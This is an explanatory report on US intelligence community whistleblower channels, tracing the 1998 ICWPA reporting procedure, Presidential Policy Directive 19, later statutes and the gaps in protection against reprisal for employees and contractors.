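# Whistleblower Channels in the US Intelligence Community and Where Their Protection Fails

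## Why intelligence staff have separate whistleblower rules

The US intelligence community (IC) consists of the 18 federal agencies and offices that do intelligence work, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates them. Their employees and contractors have their own channels for reporting wrongdoing. Congress has developed these channels since 1998, and presidential directives have added to them. DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, a history written for the Congressional Research Service, defines whistleblowers as people who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law, gross mismanagement, waste, an abuse of authority or a danger to public health and safety. Personal grievances and disputes over policy don't qualify.

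Most other federal employees rely on a different law, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. The usual reason for keeping two systems is secrecy. To prove an abuse, an intelligence employee often has to reveal information that it is a crime to share with the wrong person.

### Who may see a secret

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets three levels of classification according to the harm a leak could do: "Confidential" for damage to national security, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. Before a person can see information at any level, an agency head or delegate must have found them eligible (a security clearance), and they must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. They must also have a "need to know", which means that someone in the executive branch has determined that they require the information to carry out or assist a lawful government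 function.

The need-to-know rule makes secret work especially closed, because a Top Secret clearance alone does not give someone access to every Top Secret file. Agencies keep their most sensitive information in compartments that only named people can access, whatever clearance others hold. Obama's order requires officials who set up a "special access program", which has more restrictions than are normal for its classification level, to keep the number of people with access reasonably small. Someone who sees an abuse inside such a program may have only a few colleagues who saw it too, and cannot lawfully describe it to a friend who has the same clearance but no need to know.

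Obama also forbade officials to classify information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. An employee who thinks a document is wrongly classified may challenge its status within the agency, and then before an interagency panel, but may not release it on their own judgment.

### Why the recipient matters

Congress has never made every leak of classified information a crime, so prosecutors rely on a patchwork of statutes, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017). Which statute applies depends on what the information was, who received it and what the leaker intended. Prosecutors mainly use the Espionage Act of 1917, which punishes the transmission of national defense information to "one not entitled to receive it". For most of the Act's history they used it against spies,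 but more recently they have also used it against officials who gave secrets to the press and claimed to be serving the public.

That claim has not worked as a defense. Just Security, a national security law site, pointed out that the Act has no explicit public-interest exception. In a later edition of *Criminal Prohibitions*, the Congressional Research Service found that no defendant had been acquitted on the ground that the public interest justified the leak.

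The penalties are heavy. A court sentenced Asif Rahman, a former CIA analyst, to 37 months in prison for sending Top Secret documents to people without clearances, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-CIA Analyst Sentenced to 37 Months* (2025). Rahman's recipients were not journalists, but two prosecutions from 2026 involve the press. In January a grand jury indicted Aurelio Perez-Lugones on five counts of transmitting defense information and one of retaining it. Prosecutors stressed that the reporter he allegedly supplied was not authorized to receive it, according to their announcement in Southern Maryland News Net's *PG County Man Charged for Unlawful Transmission & Retention*. In October the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a contractor with a Top Secret clearance, whom prosecutors accuse of passing secrets to his girlfriend, the publisher of a newsletter. The affidavit against him relies on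 database access logs, badge swipes and phone records, according to Khaleej Times' *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (2026). These are allegations, but they give an idea of how much evidence a cleared employee's activity leaves.

Now suppose the same employee takes the same document to an inspector general (IG), an agency's internal watchdog. Congress has authorized IGs to receive such complaints, so the recipient is entitled to the information and the main element of the leaking offense is missing. The employee must still make the report in a permitted manner. Obama's order forbids removing classified material from official premises without authorization, so an analyst who does so to draft a complaint at home has broken the rules before filing it. Lawyers call a report made to a permitted recipient in a permitted manner a protected disclosure,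 and DeVine stresses that the whistleblower laws cover only disclosures of this kind.

### Three questions to ask of any channel

Permission to report is only part of what a whistleblower needs. Three questions have to be kept apart:

- May the person report this matter at all, given who employs them and what the matter is?
- Does the report reach someone independent of the officials whom it accuses?
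- Does the law protect the person afterwards against reprisal, meaning a punishment such as dismissal, demotion or the loss of a security clearance?

A law can give staff a way to report wrongdoing without protecting them from reprisal, and even official guidance confuses the two. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets staff report an "urgent concern", the statutory term for a serious problem in intelligence work, to Congress through an inspector general. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence tells employees in *Whistleblower Protection Laws* that the Act gives them a right to be free from retaliation. DeVine reads the same Act as a reporting procedure with no specific protection against reprisal. His reading is stronger, because Congress passed separate bans on reprisal in 2010 and 2014, which it probably would not have needed if the 1998 Act had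 already prohibited it. Before then, an employee who trusted the Act's title could have made a lawful report and had little protection against retaliation.

### What other federal employees have

The 1989 Act amended a section of civil service law, now section 2302 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, that forbids managers from punishing an employee for disclosing wrongdoing. The employee is protected, even if mistaken, when a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reasonably conclude that the government's actions showed a violation, waste, abuse or danger. The section lists many forbidden punishments, from refusing a promotion to ordering psychiatric testing, but it does not name the loss of a security clearance.

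An employee of, say, the Department of Agriculture who is punished for whistleblowing can seek a remedy outside the department. The Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal workers, can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal employment disputes, to order the department to undo the punishment. If the Special Counsel declines to act or takes too long, the employee can take the reprisal claim to the Board without it, and can appeal to a federal court if the Board rules against them.

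Congress excluded the main intelligence agencies from this system through the definition of "agency" in Section 2302, which leaves out seven bodies by name: the CIA, the NSA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and the Office of the DNI. The President may also exclude other bodies whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. According to an amendment note in the U.S. Code (2020), Congress rewrote this list in 2012 and required the President to make any such exclusion before the personnel action in dispute, so that nobody can lose the Act's protection after being punished.

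DeVine summarizes the position differently. On his account the 1989 Act excludes everyone in the IC and applies only to people who work in an unclassified environment. Both halves are too broad. The text names seven bodies, not all 18 members of the community, and staff in the intelligence offices of departments such as State or the Treasury fall outside it only if the President has made the necessary determination. Nor does the U.S. Code limit the Act to unclassified work. Section 2302 sets different rules for different recipients:

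- A disclosure to the public at large has protection only if no law specifically prohibits it and no executive order requires the information to stay secret.
- A disclosure to the Special Counsel, an IG or another official whom the agency head has designated has protection whether or not the information is classified.
- A disclosure to Congress has protection if the information is unclassified, or if the head of an agency outside the IC classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources and methods.

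Whether the 1989 Act protects an employee therefore depends mostly on who employs them. A civilian engineer on a secret Navy weapons project, outside any intelligence unit, can take classified evidence of fraud to an IG and keep the Act's protection. A CIA accountant who reports a corrupt catering contract cannot use the Act, even though the contract contains no secrets. These cases weaken the usual justification for the exclusion, which is to keep secrets out of open hearings. That aim is reasonable, but Congress already trusts the Special Counsel with classified disclosures from the rest of the government, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation.

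Other civil service rules divide the agencies differently. The FBI has its own reprisal rule, the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, with a separate list of who may receive disclosures. Another provision, the U.S. Code's *Discipline of supervisors based on retaliation against whistleblowers*, excludes every element of the IC, including the smaller offices that section 2302 does not name.

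### Who may receive a complaint

Intelligence staff have a shorter list of safe recipients. The nearest is a supervisor in the employee's chain of command, up to the head of the agency. A supervisor is often the natural person to tell first, but is also the least independent recipient, since they may have ordered the conduct or may answer to the person who did.

An agency's IG is outside that chain but inside the agency. The Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG), which Congress created in 2010 within the office of the DNI, handles matters that cross agency lines. DeVine notes that the DNI may stop an ICIG investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to Congress within seven days. The DNI, a presidential appointee, is also a permitted recipient, and many complaints must pass through the DNI to reach Congress.

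The congressional intelligence committees, one in the House and one in the Senate, are the only recipients on the list outside the executive branch. The Office of the DNI says it instructs its staff to raise a matter with the ICIG before going to the committees. Members of the armed forces formally have more freedom, because a separate statute lets them communicate with any member of Congress, but that statute has no procedure for handling classified information.

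The Gang of Eight consists of the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on the two intelligence committees. Employees don't normally choose to take complaints to this group, but the executive branch briefs only these eight people on the most sensitive subjects, and a complaint about such a subject may go no further than them.

### Who controls the secrets

An unresolved constitutional dispute underlies these procedures. Presidents have claimed constitutional authority to review the classified information that goes to Congress and to limit it where they think necessary. Obama's definition of "need to know" fits that view because it places the determination within the executive branch, so an executive official decides whether a senator needs a particular secret.

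Congress used the same phrase in the findings of the 1998 Act, which DeVine quotes, declaring that it has a "need to know" of alleged wrongdoing in the executive branch, including the IC. The argument is that the committees cannot oversee agencies whose failings they never hear about, and that employees who fear reprisal will keep quiet. Congress had also legislated on access to classified information in 1994, when it ordered the President to establish binding procedures, a requirement now in the U.S. Code's *Procedures* (2014). That is hard to reconcile with any claim that the President alone controls access, although Congress left the President to write the procedures.

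If the President controls disclosure, a statute that lets an analyst bypass the DNI and go to a committee infringes on presidential power, but an agency head who withholds a complaint is obstructing oversight if Congress has a right to know. The 1998 Act is a compromise. It lets an employee approach the committees directly, but only after notifying the agency head through the IG, and the employee must follow the agency head's directions on protecting the secrets involved. Congress also barred courts from reviewing what officials do under the Act, so judges have few chances to settle the dispute.

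The table below, drawn mostly from DeVine's history, gives the answers to the three questions for intelligence staff under the main laws up to 2022. External review panels consist of three IGs and may re-examine a reprisal claim after the agency has decided it.

| Year | Law or directive | May staff report? | Does the report reach someone independent? | Does the law protect them afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
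| 1989 | Whistleblower Protection Act | Not under this Act, at excluded agencies | No route | No |
| 1998 | Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, on an urgent concern | Yes: an IG, then the intelligence committees | No specific protection |
| 2010 | Intelligence Authorization Act for 2010 | Yes, to the new ICIG | Yes, but the DNI can halt an investigation | General ban on reprisal |
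| 2012 | Presidential Policy Directive 19 | Yes, to supervisors, IGs and the DNI | Only within the executive branch | Yes, but the agency head may reject the remedy |
| 2014 | Intelligence Authorization Act for 2014 | Adds the intelligence committees and their members | Yes | Yes, by statute, but no right to sue over a lost clearance |
| 2018 | Surveillance reauthorization act, section 110 | No major change | No major change | Extends protection to contractors |
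| 2022 | Intelligence Authorization Act for 2022 | Widens the list of supervisors | IGs alone decide what is an urgent concern | Puts external review panels into statute |
| 2022 | Intelligence Authorization Act for 2023 | An urgent concern need not involve classified information | ICIG may take matters beyond the DNI's authority | No major change |

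## The 1998 Act: how a complaint reaches Congress

### The dispute behind the Act

Until the mid-1990s, the agencies and the congressional intelligence committees handled whistleblowers through an informal understanding. Managers discouraged staff from taking secrets straight to Congress but, as far as the House Intelligence Committee knew, did not punish those who did. The committee describes this arrangement in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* (1998), the report that accompanied the House bill.

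The understanding broke down in 1996. The Director of Central Intelligence, who then led the IC, had appointed a panel to review a State Department official's alleged disclosures to a member of the House committee. The panel asked the Justice Department for a legal opinion. The committee did not name the official, but the description fits Richard Nuccio, who lost his clearance after telling a congressman about a CIA link to killings in Guatemala.

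The opinion came from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose legal views the executive branch treats as binding. OLC concluded that no Act of Congress could give lower-ranking officials the right to pass national security information to a member of Congress without authorization. It reasoned that the President, as Commander in Chief and head of the executive branch, must have "ultimate and unimpeded authority" over such information. On this view, someone in Nuccio's position needed the executive branch's permission before showing Congress classified evidence against it.

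The Senate tried to overturn the opinion by statute. It passed a provision directing the President to tell employees that no law, executive order or regulation stopped them from giving classified evidence of wrongdoing to the appropriate oversight committee or to their own representatives. The Clinton administration called this unconstitutional and threatened a veto, and House and Senate negotiators replaced the provision with a nonbinding statement. In March 1998 the Senate passed a modified version, S. 1668, by 93 votes to one, and the administration again threatened a veto.

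Porter Goss, who chaired the House committee, asked junior and mid-level intelligence officers what would encourage them to report serious problems. They all wanted a protected path through the IGs in their own agencies, and many were reluctant to "break ranks" by going outside. Goss's bill therefore sent complaints to an IG, then to the agency head, then to the committees. He took this design from older laws under which IGs reported serious problems to Congress through agency heads. The Justice Department's witness testified that Goss's bill, as introduced, was constitutional and that S. 1668 was not.

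That first draft contained a "holdback" clause, which acknowledged that an agency head could block a disclosure in exceptional cases. Officials gave the committee some reasonable examples of why they wanted one. A whistleblower might reveal a covert action that the President had disclosed to only a few congressional leaders, or a leak from the committee might alert an employee whom the FBI was investigating for espionage. Other witnesses called the clause a surrender of Congress's powers, and Goss removed it. He expected agency heads with such worries to settle them by talking to the committee. Every complaint still had to go through the agency head, however.

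Congress enacted the procedure in October 1998. The House bill would have given inspectors general 60 days to assess a complaint, but the final Act gave them 14.

### What counts as an urgent concern

The procedure is open only to someone who has an "urgent concern" to report. PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, a copy of section 3033 of title 50 of the U.S. Code updated in April 2026, gives three kinds:

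- A serious or flagrant problem, abuse, deficiency, or violation of law or executive order in the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity. It must be a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about public policy.
- A false statement to Congress, or a willful withholding from Congress, on a material fact about the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity.
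- Reprisal, or a threat of reprisal, against an employee for reporting an urgent concern.

The word "urgent" is misleading, because the definition requires seriousness but does not require the harm to be imminent. An IG may investigate ordinary mismanagement, but an employee who reports a badly run parking contract has no right under this procedure to have the report sent to Congress.

The exclusion of policy disagreements applies only to complaints about problems in an intelligence activity. An officer who thinks a lawful surveillance program is aimed at the wrong country has a policy disagreement. But if officials tell the committees that the program has ended when it hasn't, the officer can report the false statement. The case is harder when an officer believes a program is illegal but agency lawyers have approved it. The agency would probably call this a difference of opinion. The statute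 has no test for distinguishing a difference of opinion from a violation of law, and since 2022 the IG has had sole authority within the executive branch to decide.

### From the inspector general to the committees

Where an employee files a complaint depends partly on where they work. CIA staff can go to the CIA's IG, and FBI staff can go to the Justice Department's. Staff of the four big Defense Department agencies, including the NSA, can go to that department's IG or to their own agency's IG, who has seven days to forward the complaint to the department's IG. Anyone in the IC, including contractors, may use the ICIG instead, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, a copy of section 416 of title 5 updated in September 2026.

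The employee files the complaint in writing. If that isn't feasible, the IG must write down a spoken complaint and treat it as a written one. Congress added this rule in 2024, when it also opened the procedure to former employees. Under another change that year, if people come across a compartment they were never cleared for and follow the security rules in reporting it to an IG, the law treats the disclosure as authorized.

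The IG then has 14 days to decide whether the complaint "appears credible". The House Intelligence Committee wanted this to be a limited check of the allegations as the employee makes them, far short of an investigation. Since 2024, the 14 days have run from the date the employee confirms to the IG that they intend to tell Congress. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* still gives the start date as the day the ICIG receives the complaint. Someone who relied on it could wait for weeks before the 14 days had even started.

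Next the IG sends the complaint to the agency head. Under the original Act the IG sent only credible complaints. The United States Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* (2021) records that Congress deleted that condition in 2001 and told IGs to send notice of their determination "together with the complaint or information". Read literally, this means the IG must forward even a complaint he or she rejects, along with notice of the rejection. This reading fits the text better than DeVine's description, which still limits the step to credible complaints, but it makes the employee's separate right to approach the committees partly redundant.

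The agency head has seven days to forward everything to the intelligence committees and may add comments. The statute has no exception for material that the agency head considers too sensitive.

In 2014, Congress added a conflict-of-interest rule for complaints that accuse the agency head. An agency head who determines that a complaint creates a conflict returns it to the IG, who sends it to the DNI and, for agencies in the Defense Department, also to the Secretary of Defense. The rule's weakness is that the agency head decides whether a conflict exists. Section 3033 has no equivalent rule for the DNI, so the ICIG sends complaints about the DNI to the DNI.

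An employee may contact the committees directly if the IG does not find the complaint credible or does not forward it accurately. The employee must first give the agency head, through the IG, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact the committees, and then obtain and follow the agency head's directions on how to do so securely. These directions might cover which committee staff hold the right clearances or where to hand over a document. The House committee intended that the employee alone should judge whether the IG had reported the complaint accurately, and that an employee could give notice and receive directions anonymously.

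An employee's right to contact Congress directly depends on what the IG did with the complaint. If the IG finds it credible and sends it on accurately, but the agency head does not forward it to Congress, the text gives the employee no express right to do so. The House committee seems not to have noticed this gap. Its report describes a right that arises whenever a complaint does not reach Congress, which is broader than the wording of its own bill.

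The IG must tell the employee about each action within three days of it. No court may review what the IG or the agency head does under the procedure.

### An invented complaint, day by day

Suppose Ruth, an NSA analyst, discovers that her managers kept collecting Americans' messages after their legal authority expired, and told the intelligence committees that they had stopped. She files her complaint with the ICIG, so the DNI acts as the agency head. Day 1 is the day she confirms that she intends to tell Congress. The last two rows apply only if the ICIG rejects her complaint or misreports it.

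| Day | What should happen | How one official can stop it | What Ruth can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 | Ruth files her complaint | The ICIG decides that it is not an urgent concern | Tell a committee member that she filed, and when |
| 1 | Ruth confirms her intent and the 14 days begin | No one needs to: if Ruth doesn't know to confirm, no deadline runs | Confirm in writing |
| 14 | The ICIG judges credibility and sends the complaint to the DNI | The ICIG misses the deadline, or rejects or misstates the complaint | Begin the direct route |
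| 17 | The ICIG tells Ruth the outcome | The ICIG stays silent | Ask, or alert a committee member that she filed |
| 21 | The DNI forwards the complaint to the committees | The DNI keeps it | Nothing expressly; she depends on the ICIG to object |
| 24 | The ICIG tells Ruth what the DNI did | The ICIG stays silent | Ask the committees whether they have it |
| 18 | Ruth gives notice that she will go direct | The ICIG does not pass the notice to the DNI | Ask again |
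| No date | The DNI gives security guidance | The DNI gives none | Wait |

If every official meets the deadlines, the committees have Ruth's complaint within three weeks. But section 3033 sets no penalty for missing them. A lawyer might argue that the bar on judicial review covers only "an action taken", so a court could still order an official to act if the official had done nothing. Even then, Ruth would need another law that allowed her to sue, because the Act gives her no private right of action.

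Political pressure does back the deadlines. The committees can question the ICIG and the DNI and put pressure on either, if they know there is something to ask about. Ruth's right to tell a committee member that she filed, and when, is therefore quite valuable. Saying "I filed a complaint with the ICIG on March 3" reveals no secrets and gives a senator enough information to ask where the complaint is.

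The ICIG's first decision is harder for Ruth to get around. DeVine thinks Congress intended the committees to learn of a complaint even when officials decide it isn't an urgent concern, and the Act's findings support him. But the operative text is narrower. It lets Ruth go directly to the committees if the ICIG does not find her complaint credible or misreports it, and a ruling that the complaint falls outside the procedure is arguably neither.

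The ICIG may also be unable to decide whether a complaint is credible. According to the complainant's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid (2026), the ICIG told one complainant in June 2025 that the allegations, if true, were an urgent concern, but that the office could not determine whether they appeared credible. The statute does not provide for that answer. The sensible reading is that an IG who cannot decide has not found the complaint credible, so the complainant may go to Congress directly.

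The DNI's guidance is the weakest point on that route. Requiring it is reasonable, since Ruth is unlikely to know which committee staff may see material from her compartment, and a mistake could expose a source. But the requirement also lets the DNI, whom the complaint may embarrass, delay it indefinitely without ever refusing anything.

The Senate Intelligence Committee sent its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) to the full Senate in May 2026. Section 306 of the bill would let an employee go ahead without the DNI's guidance if the DNI gave none within seven days of receiving the employee's statement. Ruth could then contact the committees after day 25. The bill makes the same change for complaints to the CIA's IG but does not change section 416, so if Ruth had used the Defense Department's IG, she would still be waiting. The bill was on the Senate calendar when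 the committee published its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that August. Senator Ron Wyden had voted against the bill in committee, partly because it left out whistleblower protections that earlier committee bills had included, according to his statement in Gorge News Center's *Wyden Votes ‘No’ on Flawed 2027 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2026).

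### What the 2010 law added

Ruth could not have gone to the ICIG before the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2010 created the post. The President appoints the ICIG with the Senate's consent. Only the President can remove the ICIG, and must first give the intelligence committees 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. The ICIG may question any employee or contractor in the IC. An agency cannot refuse the ICIG a document merely because of its classification level or compartment, even though access to classified information normally depends on need to know.

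The ICIG is still not fully independent. It works under the DNI's "general supervision" and cannot subpoena any part of the IC. If staff refuse to cooperate, the DNI is responsible for having them disciplined. In July 2026 the House committee approved its own intelligence bill, which would give the ICIG additional law enforcement powers, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*.

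Under the United States Code (2021), the DNI can halt the ICIG's inspections, audits and reviews as well as its investigations, either before the work starts or while it is under way. The ICIG gets a copy of the DNI's explanation to Congress, as far as the protection of sources and methods allows, and may send the committees comments on it. This power does not excuse the DNI from forwarding a complaint, so a halt should not keep Ruth's allegations from Congress. But it could leave the committees with an allegation that no one in the executive branch is investigating.

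Against this the 2010 law set a duty on the ICIG to go to the committees without passing through the DNI. DeVine lists five situations in which the ICIG must notify them immediately and send a report:

- The ICIG and the DNI cannot resolve a difference that affects the ICIG's duties.
- An investigation or review focuses on a current or former senior intelligence official.
- The ICIG must report possible criminal conduct by such an official to the Justice Department.
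- The Justice Department tells the ICIG whether it will prosecute such an official.
- The ICIG has tried every alternative and still cannot get important documents.

The ICIG's duty to report unresolved differences with the DNI partly fills the gap in the 1998 procedure. If the DNI keeps Ruth's complaint past day 21 and the ICIG objects, the ICIG must tell the committees about the dispute, as happened in 2019. The committees may not learn what she alleged, but they will know whom to question. This safeguard depends entirely on the ICIG being willing to disagree with the DNI, because if both think her complaint should not be forwarded, the ICIG has no difference to report.

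### A route without a shield

Critics usually object that the 1998 Act gives employees a way to report to Congress but doesn't protect them from retaliation for using it. Its defenders can answer that the Act was meant to inform Congress while keeping secrets safe, and that it is unfair to judge a reporting procedure as an employment law. The Act's findings give this reply some support, since they emphasize Congress's need for information and "safeguarding the classified information involved".

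The House committee's own evidence makes the reply hard to defend. Its report describes the bill as "intended to protect employees from reprisal". It also says the committee had heard that staff wanted a recognized channel inside their agencies, protection for the secrets involved, and protection from both official and unofficial harm to their careers before they would come forward. The Act supplied only the first two. If fear of reprisal kept information from Congress, as the findings suggest, then a procedure that left that fear in place was unlikely to work well even as a way of informing Congress.

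An employee who complained to an IG in 1998 had some protection on paper, which the critics understate, because the Act's definition of reprisal points to bans already in the laws governing IGs. But the Act provided no means of enforcing those bans. It has no procedure for getting a job back, and it only lets a victim of reprisal report the reprisal as a further urgent concern. The House Intelligence Committee thought that this would force agency heads to send reports of reprisal to Congress. It might deter some managers, but it means that an employee who has just suffered for using the procedure must use it again, through the same agency head.

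The bans also covered complaints to an IG, but left open what would happen to employees who skipped the procedure and went straight to the committees. Congress declared in the findings that "no basis in law exists" for requiring prior authorization of such disclosures, and the committee meant the new procedure to be an additional option. The committee said it expected the executive branch to return to the informal tolerance it had shown such employees before 1996, but it put nothing in the bill to require this.

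## Presidential Policy Directive 19: protection against reprisal

The 1998 Act gave intelligence staff a way to report wrongdoing but no specific protection against reprisal. DeVine notes that Congress added a general ban in 2010 but gave no guidance on how to apply it. On October 10, 2012, President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19), which set out specific bans and a procedure for enforcing them. Aftergood (2012), in *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, attributed the directive to Congress's continuing failure to extend the Whistleblower Protection Act to intelligence employees. A directive binds the officials who work under the President, but a later President can withdraw it. Congress has since put most of PPD-19's terms into statute.

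### Two bans

Presidential Policy Directive 19, *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (White House, 2012), bans reprisal through personnel actions and, separately, through security clearance decisions.

The directive's personnel ban forbids managers to punish, or threaten to punish, an intelligence agency employee for a protected disclosure. It covers dismissal, demotion, transfer, a poor performance review, the loss of training that would have led to a promotion, and an order to undergo psychiatric testing. The ban does not apply to the FBI.

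The directive's ban on revoking a security clearance in reprisal applies in every executive agency. Intelligence staff need it because they cannot work without a clearance. If the directive stopped the NSA only from firing an analyst in reprisal, the agency could revoke her clearance and then remove her for not having one. The ban also helped people outside the IC, because the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 does not list the loss of a clearance among the reprisals it prohibits.

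Obama left some firings out of the personnel ban. The heads of some agencies, including the CIA, have special powers to dismiss staff on national security grounds. The CIA Director may use this power without regard to the ban if he personally decides that the ordinary procedures would be inconsistent with national security and promptly tells the agency's IG. When Congress wrote its own bans in 2014, it made a wider exception, which also covers clearances. Those bans do not apply if the CIA Director determines that the dismissal is "in the interest of the United States" and the intelligence committees are told within 30 days.

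### Whom staff may tell, and about what

Under the directive, an employee may report to a supervisor in the direct chain of command, the head of the agency, its IG, the DNI, the ICIG, or a person one of these officials has designated. The employee must reasonably believe that the information shows a breach of law, gross mismanagement or waste, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This standard is much broader than "urgent concern", so the directive protects an employee against reprisal even for a report that officials need not send to Congress. It also protects people who file a reprisal claim, testify in someone else's case, or cooperate with an IG, as long as they do not unlawfully disclose classified information.

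The directive's list of recipients did not include the intelligence committees. The directive protected a disclosure to them only if it followed the 1998 procedure, so an analyst who went straight to a committee had no protection under the directive. This was consistent with the executive branch's long-held view that the President controls who sees national security information.

### Who decides a claim

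An employee who alleges reprisal starts inside the agency, whose IG must review the claim and may recommend a remedy such as reinstatement, back pay, legal costs or damages. The agency head, who may have approved the punishment, must "carefully consider" the IG's findings and recommendations but, as DeVine points out, does not have to accept them.

If the agency's process fails, the employee can ask the ICIG for an external review panel. The ICIG may refuse, but otherwise chairs the panel and picks two other IGs, excluding the one who first handled the claim. The directive gave the panel 180 days and allowed it to decide on the file alone, without hearing witnesses.

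The panel can only make a recommendation. The agency head must again consider it carefully and tell the panel and the DNI within 90 days what he or she has done. If the agency head does not reply, the DNI must inform the President. The directive sets no other consequence, so an agency head who considers the recommendation and replies that he or she declines it has complied in full.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objects in *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* that this leaves enforcement to the people who allowed the retaliation. However, an agency head who rejects a finding by three IGs has to do so on the record, and the ICIG reports such responses each year. That may well embarrass an agency head who cares what the committees think. It will have less effect where the committees are uninterested or the agency head believes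 that the President wanted the whistleblower gone.

### What Congress turned into statute

The Intelligence Authorization Act for 2014 turned both bans into law. The personnel ban is now section 3234 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*. In that section, Congress named the intelligence committees and their individual members as permitted recipients, which Obama's directive had not done.

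The section protects only a "lawful" disclosure, however, and does not say what makes a disclosure to a committee lawful. OLC argued in 1996 that an employee needs authorization to give Congress classified information. An executive branch lawyer could argue the same and conclude that anyone who skips the 1998 procedure has acted unlawfully. But the section lists disclosures that follow the 1998 procedure separately, so its mention of the committees must protect other disclosures too. The lawyer could reply that these are disclosures of unclassified information. The text doesn't settle the point, and an employee with classified evidence would be taking a real risk by relying on it.

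The clearance ban, now section 3341(j) of the same title, has a larger gap because its list of recipients in the current U.S. Code does not include the committees. It protects disclosures to Congress that follow the 1998 procedure. For other disclosures to Congress, it provides only that the ban does not authorize a "clearance action" against an employee who lawfully informs Congress, which is weaker than forbidding one. An analyst who goes directly to a senator on the committee therefore has statutory protection for her job but no clear statutory protection for the clearance it requires. DeVine notes that the DNI's implementing rules, Intelligence Community Directive 120, have recognized disclosures to the committees since 2016. Those rules may fill the gap, but a DNI can change them.

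In some respects the statutes now protect more than the directive does. They cover reports of "mismanagement", while the directive covers only gross mismanagement. They also cover reports to a supervisor who is responsible for the subject but outside the employee's own chain of command. An employee does not lose protection by reporting orally, while off duty, or to someone who took part in the wrongdoing. Since 2022, employees also do not lose protection because they made a report in the normal course of their duties, as an auditor does when reporting fraud.

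Congress also put the external review panels into statute, in section 3236. DeVine dates this to 2022, but the U.S. Code traces the section to a law enacted on December 20, 2019. The section gives a panel 270 days instead of the directive's 180, and lets the ICIG choose members from four more agencies, including the NSA. An ICIG with a conflict of interest can have another IG chair the panel, and must tell the intelligence committees. Agency heads must now give a panel's recommendation "full consideration", but they still don't have to follow it. The ICIG still decides whether to convene a panel.

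### The contractor gap

The directive does not mention contractors, who do a great deal of intelligence work. The omission became widely known in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a Booz Allen Hamilton employee working at the NSA, leaked classified documents to the press. Snowden claimed that the official channels did not protect contractors. DeVine's account supports this claim. The 1998 Act let contractors report an urgent concern, but they had no specific protection against reprisal until January 2018. No whistleblower law would have protected Snowden for leaking classified documents to journalists, whoever employed him.

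Section 110 of the 2018 surveillance reauthorization act extended both bans to the staff of contractors and subcontractors. These workers may report to the same officials as government employees and, since December 2022, to managers in their own company.

Under the one remaining exception, a company may punish a whistleblower at an agency official's request only if the request was a "nondiscretionary directive" within the official's authority. If the NSA orders a company to take an engineer off a contract and leaves it no choice, the company has a defense. Until 2022 the personnel ban did not cover agency officials who gave such orders either, so the engineer might have had no one to file a complaint against. It now covers them, but an official could argue that the exception protects whoever gave the order as well as the company. The engineer's best answer is that no official has authority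 to order a reprisal.

The next table combines the statutes with DeVine's account of the DNI's rules.

| Who | Punishment through the job | Punishment through the clearance | External review panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of an intelligence agency | Directive and section 3234 | Directive and section 3341(j) | Both kinds of claim |
| Contractor's employee at an intelligence agency | Section 3234 since 2018, with the exception for agency orders | Section 3341(j) since 2018, and the DNI's rules | Both kinds of claim, but the statute does not mention giving the job back |
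| Member of the armed forces in an intelligence agency | Separate military law, section 1034 of title 10 | The DNI's rules; section 3341(j) does not mention service members | Clearance claims, under the DNI's rules |
| FBI employee | Separate law, section 2303 of title 5 | Directive and section 3341(j) | Clearance claims only |

The military law is better than the intelligence statutes in one way, because it expressly forbids retaliatory investigations. Section 3234 does not mention investigations, though the loss of a clearance often begins with one. Employees of FBI contractors also gained protection in 2018.

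### If a President revoked the directive

PPD-19 still appears to be in force, though the evidence is indirect. The federal inspectors general present it as current law in *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*. The General Services Administration listed its policy implementing the directive, *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (2013), as active with an expiry date of July 31, 2026.

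Revoking the directive would harm civilians' security clearance claims least, because section 3341(j) has its own appeal procedure, burden of proof and remedies, and section 3236 would still provide for the review panels.

Personnel claims would lose more protection if a President revoked the directive and put nothing in its place. Section 3234 forbids reprisal but leaves enforcement to the President, who must follow civil service procedures "to the fullest extent possible". Each agency IG's duty to review a personnel claim comes from the directive, so without it an employee would still have the right but nowhere to assert it. The panel might not help, since it takes only claimants who have exhausted "the applicable review process", and an agency could argue that a person who never had a process has not exhausted one. It is more sensible to treat such a person as having met the requirement,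 but the ICIG would have to agree.

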